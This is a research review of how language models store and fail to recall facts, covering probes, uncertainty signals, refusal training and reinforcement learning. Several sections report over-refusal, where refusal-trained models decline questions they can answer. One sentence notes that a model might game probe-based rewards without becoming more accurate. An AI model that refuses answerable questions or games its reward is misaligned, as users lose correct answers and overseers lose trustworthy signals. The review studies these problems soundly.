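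*Inside-Out* goes further and looks for right answers that a model practically never produces. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of music and the authors of books. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. They then measured how well different scores rank the answers:

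K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Two kinds of score use only the model's output. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the other is the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The third comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. The table shows the scores for a real example from Gemma, the question "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

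| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

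The probe ranks both correct answers above all incorrect ones, although the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Across all questions, the probe's average K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because asking Llama whether an answer was true already worked fairly well.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On about one in six of these questions (9% of the total), the probe still ranked the correct answer first, even though the model had not generated it in any of the samples. A method that relies on retries would count every one of these as a missing fact.

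There are reasons to be careful with this result. A random ranking would sometimes succeed too. In the Volvo example, it would put both correct answers on top once in 15 tries, though the chance is much lower when the model gives many different wrong answers. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so a probe could do well by scoring answers higher when they repeat part of the question. Every probe score is also below 0.5, the usual cut-off, so a detector using that cut-off would have rejected the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

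Adding the correct answer to the list also makes the test more like multiple choice than recall. The probe was much less useful when it had only the models' own answers to choose from. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% with the correct answer added to the list.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, because the probes make different comparisons. Cheang and colleagues compare answers to different questions, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the model has more information about some people than others. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranks answers to the same question, and it was trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to questions that the model could mostly answer. Both answers in a pair concern the same subject, so the probe can't separate them by how much information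 the model has about that subject.

A researcher with an answer key could therefore use a ranking probe to look for corrupted recall. If the probe ranks the right answer above every wrong one, that is some evidence the model has stored it. But a low rank proves little, since another probe might have found the information. A chatbot in ordinary use has no answer key and can rank only the answers it generates.

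### Different signals for different errors

Without an answer key, a chatbot has to rely on signals of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested published methods on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing three kinds of signal. *Verbal* signals come from doubt expressed in the response, *consistency* signals from whether several responses agree, and *internal* signals from the hidden states or other parts of the computation.

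Of the three kinds of signal, verbal signals were the best at flagging questions where the model expressed doubt under some wording. They were the worst at flagging persistent errors, which no wording corrected, probably because these errors contain no words of doubt. Internal signals were the best at flagging persistent errors, and flagged them more often than recoverable ones. Methods based on consistency were the best at correcting recoverable errors, where the model can give different answers to the same question.

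Like Cheang's probes, the internal signals more easily detected the errors that look more like confabulation. But the evidence for each kind of signal is thin. Kim and colleagues tested two methods with verbal signals, three with consistency signals and four with internal signals, and some methods used more than one kind. They also measured how many wrong answers each method flagged without accounting for the correct answers it flagged by mistake, so a method that flagged every answer would look perfect.

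The seven uncertainty-based methods missed many errors of every kind:

| Share of wrong answers missed | Persistent | Recoverable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without the invitation to say "I don't know" | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Labels with the invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

These are averages over methods whose results varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points. Only the labels differ between the two rows. The few errors that stayed persistent with the invitation were those where the model never expressed doubt, and the methods missed half of them.

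In principle, a developer could combine the signals. An internal warning with consistent answers would suggest a confabulation, and a warning with varied answers would suggest that another wording might help. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and it might not work well because models also vary their answers when they have nothing stored.

### What the question gives away

A probe can seem to detect what a model knows when it is only picking up features of the question. If a model does badly on questions about recent events, for example, a classifier can predict many of its errors from the year alone. Kazei therefore compared each probe with four simple classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. One used the words of the question and another used numerical features such as its length. A third also had the topic, and the fourth had the topic and a label for how hard the question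 was meant to be. Kazei credited each probe only with the accuracy it added to the best of the four.

On Kazei's 784 questions, this left little that could predict whether Qwen3 1.7B would answer correctly. The probe beat the best simple classifier by 2.4 percentage points on all the questions and by 3.0 on those about earlier events, but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the ordinary variation between test runs. The comparison is strict because the difficulty label isn't part of the question's text and predicts a lot by itself. Qwen answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events.

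The probe helped more with predicting whether the model would decline or answer wrongly. It added 7.4 points in Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is again within the variation between runs. Kazei points out that the model has to select a refusal before it writes the first word, so its hidden state must contain that information. The model need not represent whether an answer is true, since that also depends on the world.

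The correctness signal is weaker in Qwen than in Llama. Kazei repeated the comparison on two other question sets, PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and not-right answers. The probe added 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 in Qwen3 1.7B.

Some of Llama's advantage comes from refusals, which this comparison counts as not right. Llama declined 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen fewer than 2%. But when Kazei removed the refusals, the probe still added 20.8 and 17.7 points in Llama, so most of the signal concerns whether an attempted answer is right. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3 4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and the probe added only 5.8 points in Qwen on PopQA.

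Kazei's probes read the hidden state before the model starts to answer, but Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the answer. A probe placed there might also find a stronger signal in Qwen.

The three-way classifier needs this control even more than the correctness probes do, but Simhi and colleagues compared it only with random guessing. Their labels for known and missing facts come from different questions, and the wording of a question can reveal which label it has. For example, Mistral could answer what colour the stars on the United States flag are, but it never correctly answered which insect Isle of Wight disease affects. A person who had never used Mistral could guess which fact it was more likely to have stored. A classifier that guessed the same way would misclassify obscure facts that the model has stored but fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that much of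 the corrupted recall in the strongest models involves obscure facts.

### Do probes work on new questions?

A probe that learned only patterns specific to one question set should fail on another. Orgad and colleagues trained correctness probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but their advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers subtracted the score of a simple detector based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It survived mainly between similar tasks, such as TriviaQA and other sets of factual questions. This weakens the evidence for a general signal of truth. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a probe that was reliably wrong on a new dataset as a success.

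Kazei moved probes between the new question set, PopQA and TriviaQA without retraining them, and compared them with a baseline that always chose the more common label. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes' average advantage over this baseline fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 points, so they kept 81% of it. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average. Gemma's probes had worked better than Qwen's on the questions they were trained for, so a good score on one dataset doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will work on another.

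Kazei suggests that Llama's signal comes from its later training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. But Kazei didn't vary the training to test its effect on this signal or on the models' different refusal behavior.

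## Do the different tests sort the same errors the same way?

Training a probe to separate corrupted recall from confabulation requires labeled examples of each, and researchers label them differently, using terms that look like synonyms but have different meanings. Most agree that the distinction matters. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, and 19 picked whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it as one of the most important ways to classify errors.

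Suppose a model names the Stone Roses whenever someone asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, in any wording and however long the model thinks. When it continues a Wikipedia article about Oasis, though, it correctly fills in "the Boardwalk" as the place of their first gig. Four tests would label the error like this:

| Test | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | HK− (fact missing) | The model is never right in six tries |
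| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation | No rewording brings out the right answer or any doubt |
| Calderon and colleagues | Recall failure | The model completes the passage but can't answer the question |
| Cheang and colleagues | Associated or unassociated | It depends on whether the answer changes when the model can't use the club's name |

None of these labels is a mistake. In the first two tests, the model always has to name the band. In the passage, it has to name the club, and Calderon and colleagues treat the two directions as one fact. Anyone who thinks a model has to learn each direction separately would prefer the labels from the first two tests.

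Researchers also define "confabulation" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording of the question corrects, and they say the model may either lack the fact or be unable to retrieve it. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use it for wrong answers that change from one try to the next. The Stone Roses answer stays the same each time, so it is not a confabulation by their definition.

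### Associated errors and stored answers

The labels that Cheang and colleagues use sound closest to the split between corrupted recall and confabulation, but they answer another question. An error is associated if it depends on what the model has learned about the subject, and it is corrupted recall if the model has stored the right answer. Crossing the two gives four cases:

| | Wrong answer depends on the subject (associated) | Wrong answer hardly depends on the subject (unassociated) |
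|---|---|---|
| Right answer stored | Corrupted recall: the model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, but names Honolulu when asked another way | Corrupted recall: the model can give the genre of *Battlefield Play4Free*, but guesses when the question says "BFP4F" |
| Right answer not stored | Confabulation: the model has linked Obama with Chicago, but never learned where he was born | Confabulation: the model says that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland |

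Obama appears twice because the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model stores the right one. Most models probably store Honolulu, but they are less likely to store the answers to the questions Cheang and colleagues asked, which were about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. A model that never learned the name of a singer's mother might name the singer's sister instead, because the sister's name often appears with the singer's. That error would be both associated and a confabulation.

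Cheang and colleagues labelled each answer from a single attempt and didn't check whether the model could give the right one in other circumstances. So nobody knows how many of the associated errors are corrupted recall or how many of the unassociated ones are confabulations.

### What one lucky answer can do

For Kim and colleagues, a single right answer is enough to show that a model can reach a fact. Suppose a model doesn't store the fact, but each guess has a 2% chance of being right. The chance of at least one hit in 30 independent tries is

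1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Nearly half of such confabulations would then pass for corrupted recall if the tries were independent. But a model tends to repeat its guesses, which lowers the figure. If 30 rewordings varied the guess only as much as five independent tries would, the figure would be about 10%. Kim and colleagues test only questions that the model first got wrong, so a model that always repeated its first guess would never guess right.

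They checked that their paraphrases contained no hints and that the labels stabilized as they added more paraphrases. They ran the second check to see how many paraphrases a researcher needs, but it also helps show whether the hits were luck. If each try had a 2% chance of a lucky hit, the share of questions with at least one would be 18% after 10 tries, 33% after 20 and 45% after 30. It would still be rising at that point, whereas the measured share leveled off.

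The number of right answers supports the same conclusion. For half of the recoverable questions, Llama answered correctly on at least about four of the 30 paraphrases, and Gemma on at least about five. A model with a 2% chance per try would get at least four right less than 1% of the time.

Neither result rules out guessing when a question has only a few plausible answers. A model that guesses correctly 15% of the time would average 4.5 hits in 30 tries, and its curve would also flatten early. Researchers could measure this by choosing a plausible wrong answer to each question in advance and counting how often the model gives it in response to the paraphrases.

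### One success or four

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, and as known only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose the model passes every question with probability 0.9, independently. Then

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 0.99

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

A third of the facts would look stored but not known, even though the model is equally accurate on all six questions. If it instead got either all or none of the questions about each fact right, both figures would be 90%.

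In Calderon and colleagues' results, GPT-5 without thinking passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. It would pass all four for 61% if success in one direction were independent of success in the other, and for 74% if the successes overlapped as much as possible. The actual figure is about 65%, close to what independence would give. If Calderon and colleagues had defined recall by the direct questions alone, GPT-5 would have failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%.

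They did test several of their other choices:

- They tried five other pass marks, up to 99% of responses correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of errors under stricter marks.
- They handled vague and partly correct answers in three ways. This hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro, but the share of facts that Gemma 3 1B had encoded ranged from 14% to 22%.
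- They looked for facts that a model knew without thinking but had not encoded. These made up no more than about 0.5%, so the passages rarely miss a fact that the model can recall unaided.
- They resampled the responses and found that eight per question fix the overall share of passes to within about half a percentage point.

The last check concerns totals. Individual labels can still be unreliable, because chance affects which label a fact gets even when the model's accuracy on it is fixed. If a model gets a fact right 60% of the time on every question, the fact has about a 59% chance of passing any one question, which takes at least five right answers out of eight. If the questions are independent, the fact has an 84% chance of counting as encoded and a 12% chance of counting as known.

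### When does a model know a fact?

Philosophers have argued about what counts as knowing for much longer than computer scientists have. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, apply five of their definitions to language models:

- The model is confident of a true statement, of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it.
- The model is confident of a true statement and there is some justification for it, such as a rationale the model can give.
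- The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank", a store from which known statements can be extracted.
- The model is confident of a true statement because it is aiming at the truth, and not by accident.
- The model probably gets the statement right, along with other relevant statements that follow from it.

Much research on language models uses a weaker standard than any of these and counts a fact as known if the model correctly completes one sentence about it. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may give Berlin after "The capital of Germany is" and Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

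Kim's test is similarly lenient, since one right answer outweighs any number of wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues' six tries measure something like confidence, but they all use the same wording. Calderon's four questions come closer to the first definition, although they don't test what follows from a fact. For example, a model that gives Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's club should presumably also give Miami as his home.

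By the first definition, corrupted recall can't be an error about something the model knows. A model that answers Oasis, then the Stone Roses when the question is reworded, contradicts itself, so it doesn't know who played first at the Boardwalk. It may still have stored the answer, which is a good reason to talk about stored facts instead of known ones. The first definition is also very demanding, since hardly anyone believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The fifth is easier to test because it covers only relevant consequences and allows some mistakes. There is no consensus on which definition to use, and when Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, they found that the two groups preferred different ones.

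The fourth definition suggests a way to detect lucky guesses. Fierro and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers discarded facts that a model could predict without crucial parts of the question, since it was only guessing them. Blocking attention to the subject's name, as Cheang and colleagues do, could identify guesses among right answers as well as wrong ones. If a model still gives the right birthplace when it can't use the person's name, the answer is weak evidence that it has stored anything about that person.

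### Is storage a matter of degree?

Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum from almost no association between a question and its answer to a strong one. They study only the two ends, and few questions in their trial fell in between. But most of the errors in Kim and colleagues' study were recoverable, and most of those recoverable errors fall in between. The two findings are compatible. Simhi and colleagues started with all questions, including the many that a model always gets right, and repeated them in much the same form. Kim and colleagues started with errors and varied the wording, which reveals more partial successes.

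Reporting how often the model is right, instead of labeling its errors, keeps more information, though it measures how easily the model produces a fact, which may differ from how well the model has stored it. *Inside-Out* uses another graded measure, the share of answer pairs ranked in the right order, but a probe and the model's output can give very different shares, as they did for the Volvo B58.

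The share also depends on which wrong answers are compared with the right one. *Inside-Out* warns that randomly chosen wrong answers are often so obviously wrong that any method can rank them below the right one. A model could then seem to know a fact well only because the alternatives were easy to rule out.

Storage probably comes in degrees, but nobody has a way to measure it that doesn't depend on the test. A model that produces a fact once in 30 tries may have stored it weakly, or may have stored it well but usually produce a stronger competing answer. Kim's test labels both errors recoverable, although more training data might help with the first and better recall with the second.

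### Two tests on the same questions

No published study seems to have run the four tests above on the same set of one model's wrong answers, which would be the obvious way to measure how far their labels agree. An error that stays wrong in all of Kim's rewordings and settings would almost certainly be wrong in all six of Simhi's tries as well, so those two tests should differ mainly on facts that are labelled missing under Simhi's test but can be recovered under Kim's. The number of such facts is unknown.

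*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) used the same multiple-choice questions to compare six other tests of whether a model knows an answer. One has the model give a confidence score. Another adds "none of the above" to the options and treats that choice as a sign of ignorance. For Mistral 7B, these two tests agreed on 54% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, but only 7% in HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

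Two coin tosses agree half the time, so 7% agreement can't be random noise. One method classified nearly all the questions as known to the model, and the other classified very few that way. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the low agreement to the methods' different thresholds, which are easier to fix than a disagreement over which questions are harder for the model.

But single methods were unstable too. One of them treats a low answer probability as a sign of ignorance. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the set of questions it flagged changed considerably. Of the questions it flagged for Mistral in at least one order, it flagged only 28% in both. Larger models didn't reliably give more consistent results. But these methods mostly measure confidence, and a model can be confident of a falsehood, so the low agreement doesn't carry over directly to tests that look for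 the right answer.

*Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) compares two tests for stored facts. For one type of fact, direct questions identified 110 cases in which the model had the knowledge. An easier task, judging whether one statement follows from another, identified 436. On a shared set of cases, the two tests detected similar amounts of knowledge.

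*Inside-Out* comes closest to comparing tests on the same errors. In that paper, repeated sampling and a probe disagreed on about one in six of the questions that sampling never got right.

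## Can training teach a model to decline when it lacks the fact?

To train a model to say "I don't know" more often, developers must first test what it has stored so they can decide which questions it should decline. In the usual method, *refusal training*, they ask the model a large set of questions and check its answers. They pair the questions it got wrong with "I don't know", keep the correct answers for the rest, and fine-tune the model on the result. *R-Tuning* (2023) proposed this because ordinary fine-tuning forces a model to give answers it never learned.

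The result depends on how carefully the developers test the model. According to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), R-Tuning asks each question only once. If a model names Oasis in half of its attempts, this training has an even chance of teaching it to decline the Boardwalk question.

Meta used a more careful version for its Llama 3 models, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in six steps:

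1. Meta takes a passage from the data on which it trained Llama 3.
2. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage.
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times.
4. Llama 3 grades the answers, using the passage as the reference.
5. Llama 3 also grades how informative the answers are.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which goes into the training data.

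Questions that Llama 3 sometimes answers correctly, or already answers vaguely, therefore get no refusal. Some of the training data is false, which makes grading against the passage less reliable, so Meta added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

But Llama 3 was trained on each of these passages, so a consistently wrong answer may still be corrupted recall. Unlike Calderon's procedure, Meta's doesn't test whether the model can complete the passage.

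### Which errors can a model learn to decline?

Cheang and colleagues ran refusal training separately on errors that depend on the person in the question (associated) and errors that hardly do (unassociated). Each training set paired 1,000 errors of one type with refusals in ten stock phrasings, and also included 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with its answers unchanged. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 200 new questions of each type and counted any response that matched a stock phrasing as a refusal.

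After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of the new questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly, a problem researchers call *over-refusal*. The training hardly transferred to associated errors, since the model declined those questions about as often as ones it could answer.

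Training directly on associated errors did little better. LLaMA declined 33% of associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. The 33% is only 5 points higher than the rate for the model trained without associated errors, and with 200 questions a gap of that size could easily be chance. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern.

Overlapping hidden states would explain this. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model uses for every question, so questions with similar hidden states tend to get similar responses. Cheang and colleagues measured the overlap with the *silhouette coefficient*, which for a single hidden state is

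s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to the other states in the same group, and b is the average distance to the states in the other group. The average coefficient is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they are mixed together. In LLaMA, it was 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. The associated errors also differed greatly from each other, so training a model to decline many of them teaches it little that applies to others.

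*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* explains over-refusal in a similar way. When two questions have similar hidden states but the training data pairs one with an answer and the other with "I don't know", the model may learn to decline both.

The overlap isn't complete, since Cheang's best probe could partly separate associated errors from correct answers. The training was also light, using a small adapter and one pass through 2,000 examples. Heavier training might raise the 33%, though it could also make the model decline more questions it can answer.

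If these rates held across all 12,293 original questions, training on unassociated errors would cut LLaMA's false answers from about 71% of the questions to 19%, and its correct answers from 28.5% to 20%. Associated errors, which existing detectors miss, would make up more than two fifths of the remaining false answers, up from about a sixth.

Some of the 82% may be refusals to answer questions whose answers LLaMA had stored, so these results don't directly show how well a model can learn to decline when it lacks a fact.

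### Why guessing pays

Refusal training also works against the incentive to guess that most tests create. OpenAI's researchers compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score, even for a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

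"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit for it. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests will tend to train it to guess.

Next-word training also favors guessing over declining. The researchers show mathematically that when facts follow no pattern, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about as large a share of them wrong as the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

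OpenAI's researchers propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it should be before answering. If that target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline.

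This rule suits confabulation, where the chance of a lucky guess is usually small, but it helps much less with corrupted recall. Suppose a model names the right band in 60% of its attempts. Under a 75% confidence target it should always decline, even though a user who asked twice would probably have seen the right answer. If the model strongly associates the question with the wrong band, it may be confident enough to answer under any reasonable target. A higher penalty for wrong answers would make the model decline in some cases of corrupted recall, but it would still make its most confident errors.

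### Rewarding refusals only where the fact seems missing

Developers can build this kind of scoring into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. A common three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This matches OpenAI's rule with a target of 50%, except that nobody tells the model what the target is.

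Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this reward can teach a model to decline everything. Their training method compares each response with the others to the same question. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two refusals. The average reward is −0.75, so the refusals score above average and become more likely, even though the model might have found the right answer with more attempts. Early in training, groups of responses containing only wrong answers and refusals far outnumber the other groups that affect how often the model declines. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B soon declined 100% of the questions. All its responses then earned the same reward, which left the method no differences to learn from.

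Their alternative first sorts the questions by whether the model's responses show that it knows the fact. If at least one response in the group is right, the fact counts as known, and the reward penalises refusals as heavily as wrong answers.

| Responses to the question | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | – | +1 | −1 |

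The full method has two stages. In the first, half the questions use this sorted reward and the other half use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to keep trying to answer. In the second, all questions use the sorted reward. Because the sorting happens during training, a question changes category when the model starts to get it right.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

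| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to decline if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 44.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 49.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56.3 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 59.8 |
| Sorted reward only | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 61.0 |
| Full two-stage method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 66.8 |

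The reliability score is

(1 − declined) × (1 − wrong) + declined × correct

The two-stage method has the best score, but sorting accounts for little of the gain. By itself, the sorted reward scored only 1.2 points higher than the unsorted one, with slightly more correct answers and rather more wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from adding the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage. Gao and colleagues don't compare the two-stage method with a version that uses an unsorted reward, so the benefit of sorting within the full method is unclear.

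The model that never declined also gave 13.6 points more correct answers than the full method. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, but others may be facts that the more cautious model still stores but no longer gives.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search the web, estimates the chance that the model will answer each question correctly and rewards refusal more when that chance is low. This avoids dividing facts into known and missing, but a low estimate can't show why the model usually fails on a question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for refusing reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

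### What else refusal training changes

Over-refusal can be much worse on questions unlike those in training. In Gao's tests, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 81.7% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, before refusal training. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, it declined 87.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions and got only 10.3% right. The unsorted three-way reward also lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model declined 28.1% of them. With the two-stage method, accuracy fell only to 62.5%.

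Training can also teach a model to decline only when instructed to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. *R-Tuning*, by contrast, describes declining as a general skill that models can apply to new tasks.

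The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second substantially reduced correct answers and general ability, while the reverse order preserved both.

### Using probes as the reward

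Reinforcement learning needs a way to score responses, but checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on Gemma 3 12B instead. The first two probes find factual claims in the model's answer and estimate which are false. The model then reviews each suspect claim and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model based on those scores.

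The whole system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 points came from the trained model's ordinary answers. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 points. Fixing or retracting the false claims themselves contributed the other 13. Monitoring the original model and inserting its own corrections achieved about half of the total reduction without reinforcement learning.

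Prasad and colleagues want the model to correct what it knows and retract what it doesn't, which is close to treating corrupted recall and confabulation differently. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. A model that can correct its own claim without looking anything up has probably stored the fact, so many of the corrected errors were presumably corrupted recall. But a retraction doesn't show the fact was missing, because the probes were not trained to recognise stored facts and the researchers pushed the model towards a fixed ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

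The side effects were mostly small. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't avoiding errors by saying less. Its MMLU score fell by 2 points, while other benchmark scores changed little. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the model's writing break down. A model might also learn to score well on the probes without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They also used another AI model with web search to confirm that false claims had fallen.

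### Does sorting the errors first help?

No published study seems to have compared refusal training that pools all errors with refusal training that first separates corrupted recall from confabulation. Cheang and colleagues trained on each of their error types separately but never on a mixture. Gao's comparison is the closest, but it sorts questions by whether a few responses include a right answer, and its two rewards also differ in how much they give for refusing.

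The evidence that sorting helps is better when the aim is to teach a model facts. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on a collection of safety and compliance documents. They tested whether the model could recognise, recall and apply the facts, and used the results to choose whether to show it the facts again, have it practise recalling them or have it practise applying them. The model scored 58.9, compared with 53.8 when they chose the training only from which questions it failed. When they kept using the first diagnosis as training went on, the score fell to 39.0, which was worse than not sorting at all. However, their diagnosis describes the model as a whole rather than each fact, and none of the training taught the model to decline.

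Most of GPT-5.2's errors on Calderon's questions involved facts it had encoded, so pairing every error with "I don't know" would mostly teach it to withhold facts it has stored. This is the main argument for sorting errors by whether the model has stored the fact before refusal training. Meta takes the simple precaution of leaving out questions that a model sometimes answers correctly. Cheang's experiment could test whether more careful sorting is worth the effort by adding just a third training set with both kinds of error and a check of which wrong answers the model can correct when someone rewords the question.

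## Can training recover stored facts without encouraging invention?

Developers could train a model to produce its stored facts more reliably instead of teaching it to decline. *Beyond Reasoning* tests this with reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

The researchers trained three models to answer with a short name or phrase, without reasoning first. Separate runs used 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, 10,000 from Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA. The model answered each question five times, and a larger Qwen model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Training went through the questions eight times. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so that a model couldn't score by memorising answers.

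| Accuracy before and after training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Accuracy rose by about 10 points on average, excluding SimpleQA, where the models rarely gave a right answer to reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers changed accuracy on Natural Questions by less than 3 points. Taking the original model's most common answer out of 32 attempts helped little, since the right answer usually wasn't the most common one.

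### How training strengthens a rare right answer

The training method scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model names Oasis in 1% of its answers to the Boardwalk question. The five answers it gives in each pass will usually all be wrong, and the model learns nothing from them because their rewards are equal. But the chance that at least one of its 40 answers over eight passes names Oasis is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If one answer in a pass does, the rewards for that pass are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of 2, and each wrong one gets −0.5.

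Training then makes Oasis more probable and the other bands less probable. If one update raised the probability of Oasis from 1% to 2%, the chance of it appearing in the next five answers would rise from about 5% to 10%, making another reward more likely. If the model already named Oasis in four of its five answers, each of those four would get an advantage of only 0.5. Training therefore reinforces a right answer most strongly when it is rare.

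This helps explain why models gained more from training on questions they had never answered correctly than on questions they often got right. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training, then trained models on equal-sized subsets grouped by the number of correct answers. Training only on questions with no correct answers produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 70% for questions with 3 to 64 correct answers and 31% for those with more. Many of the facts the model never got right were probably stored but hard to reach. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 samples.

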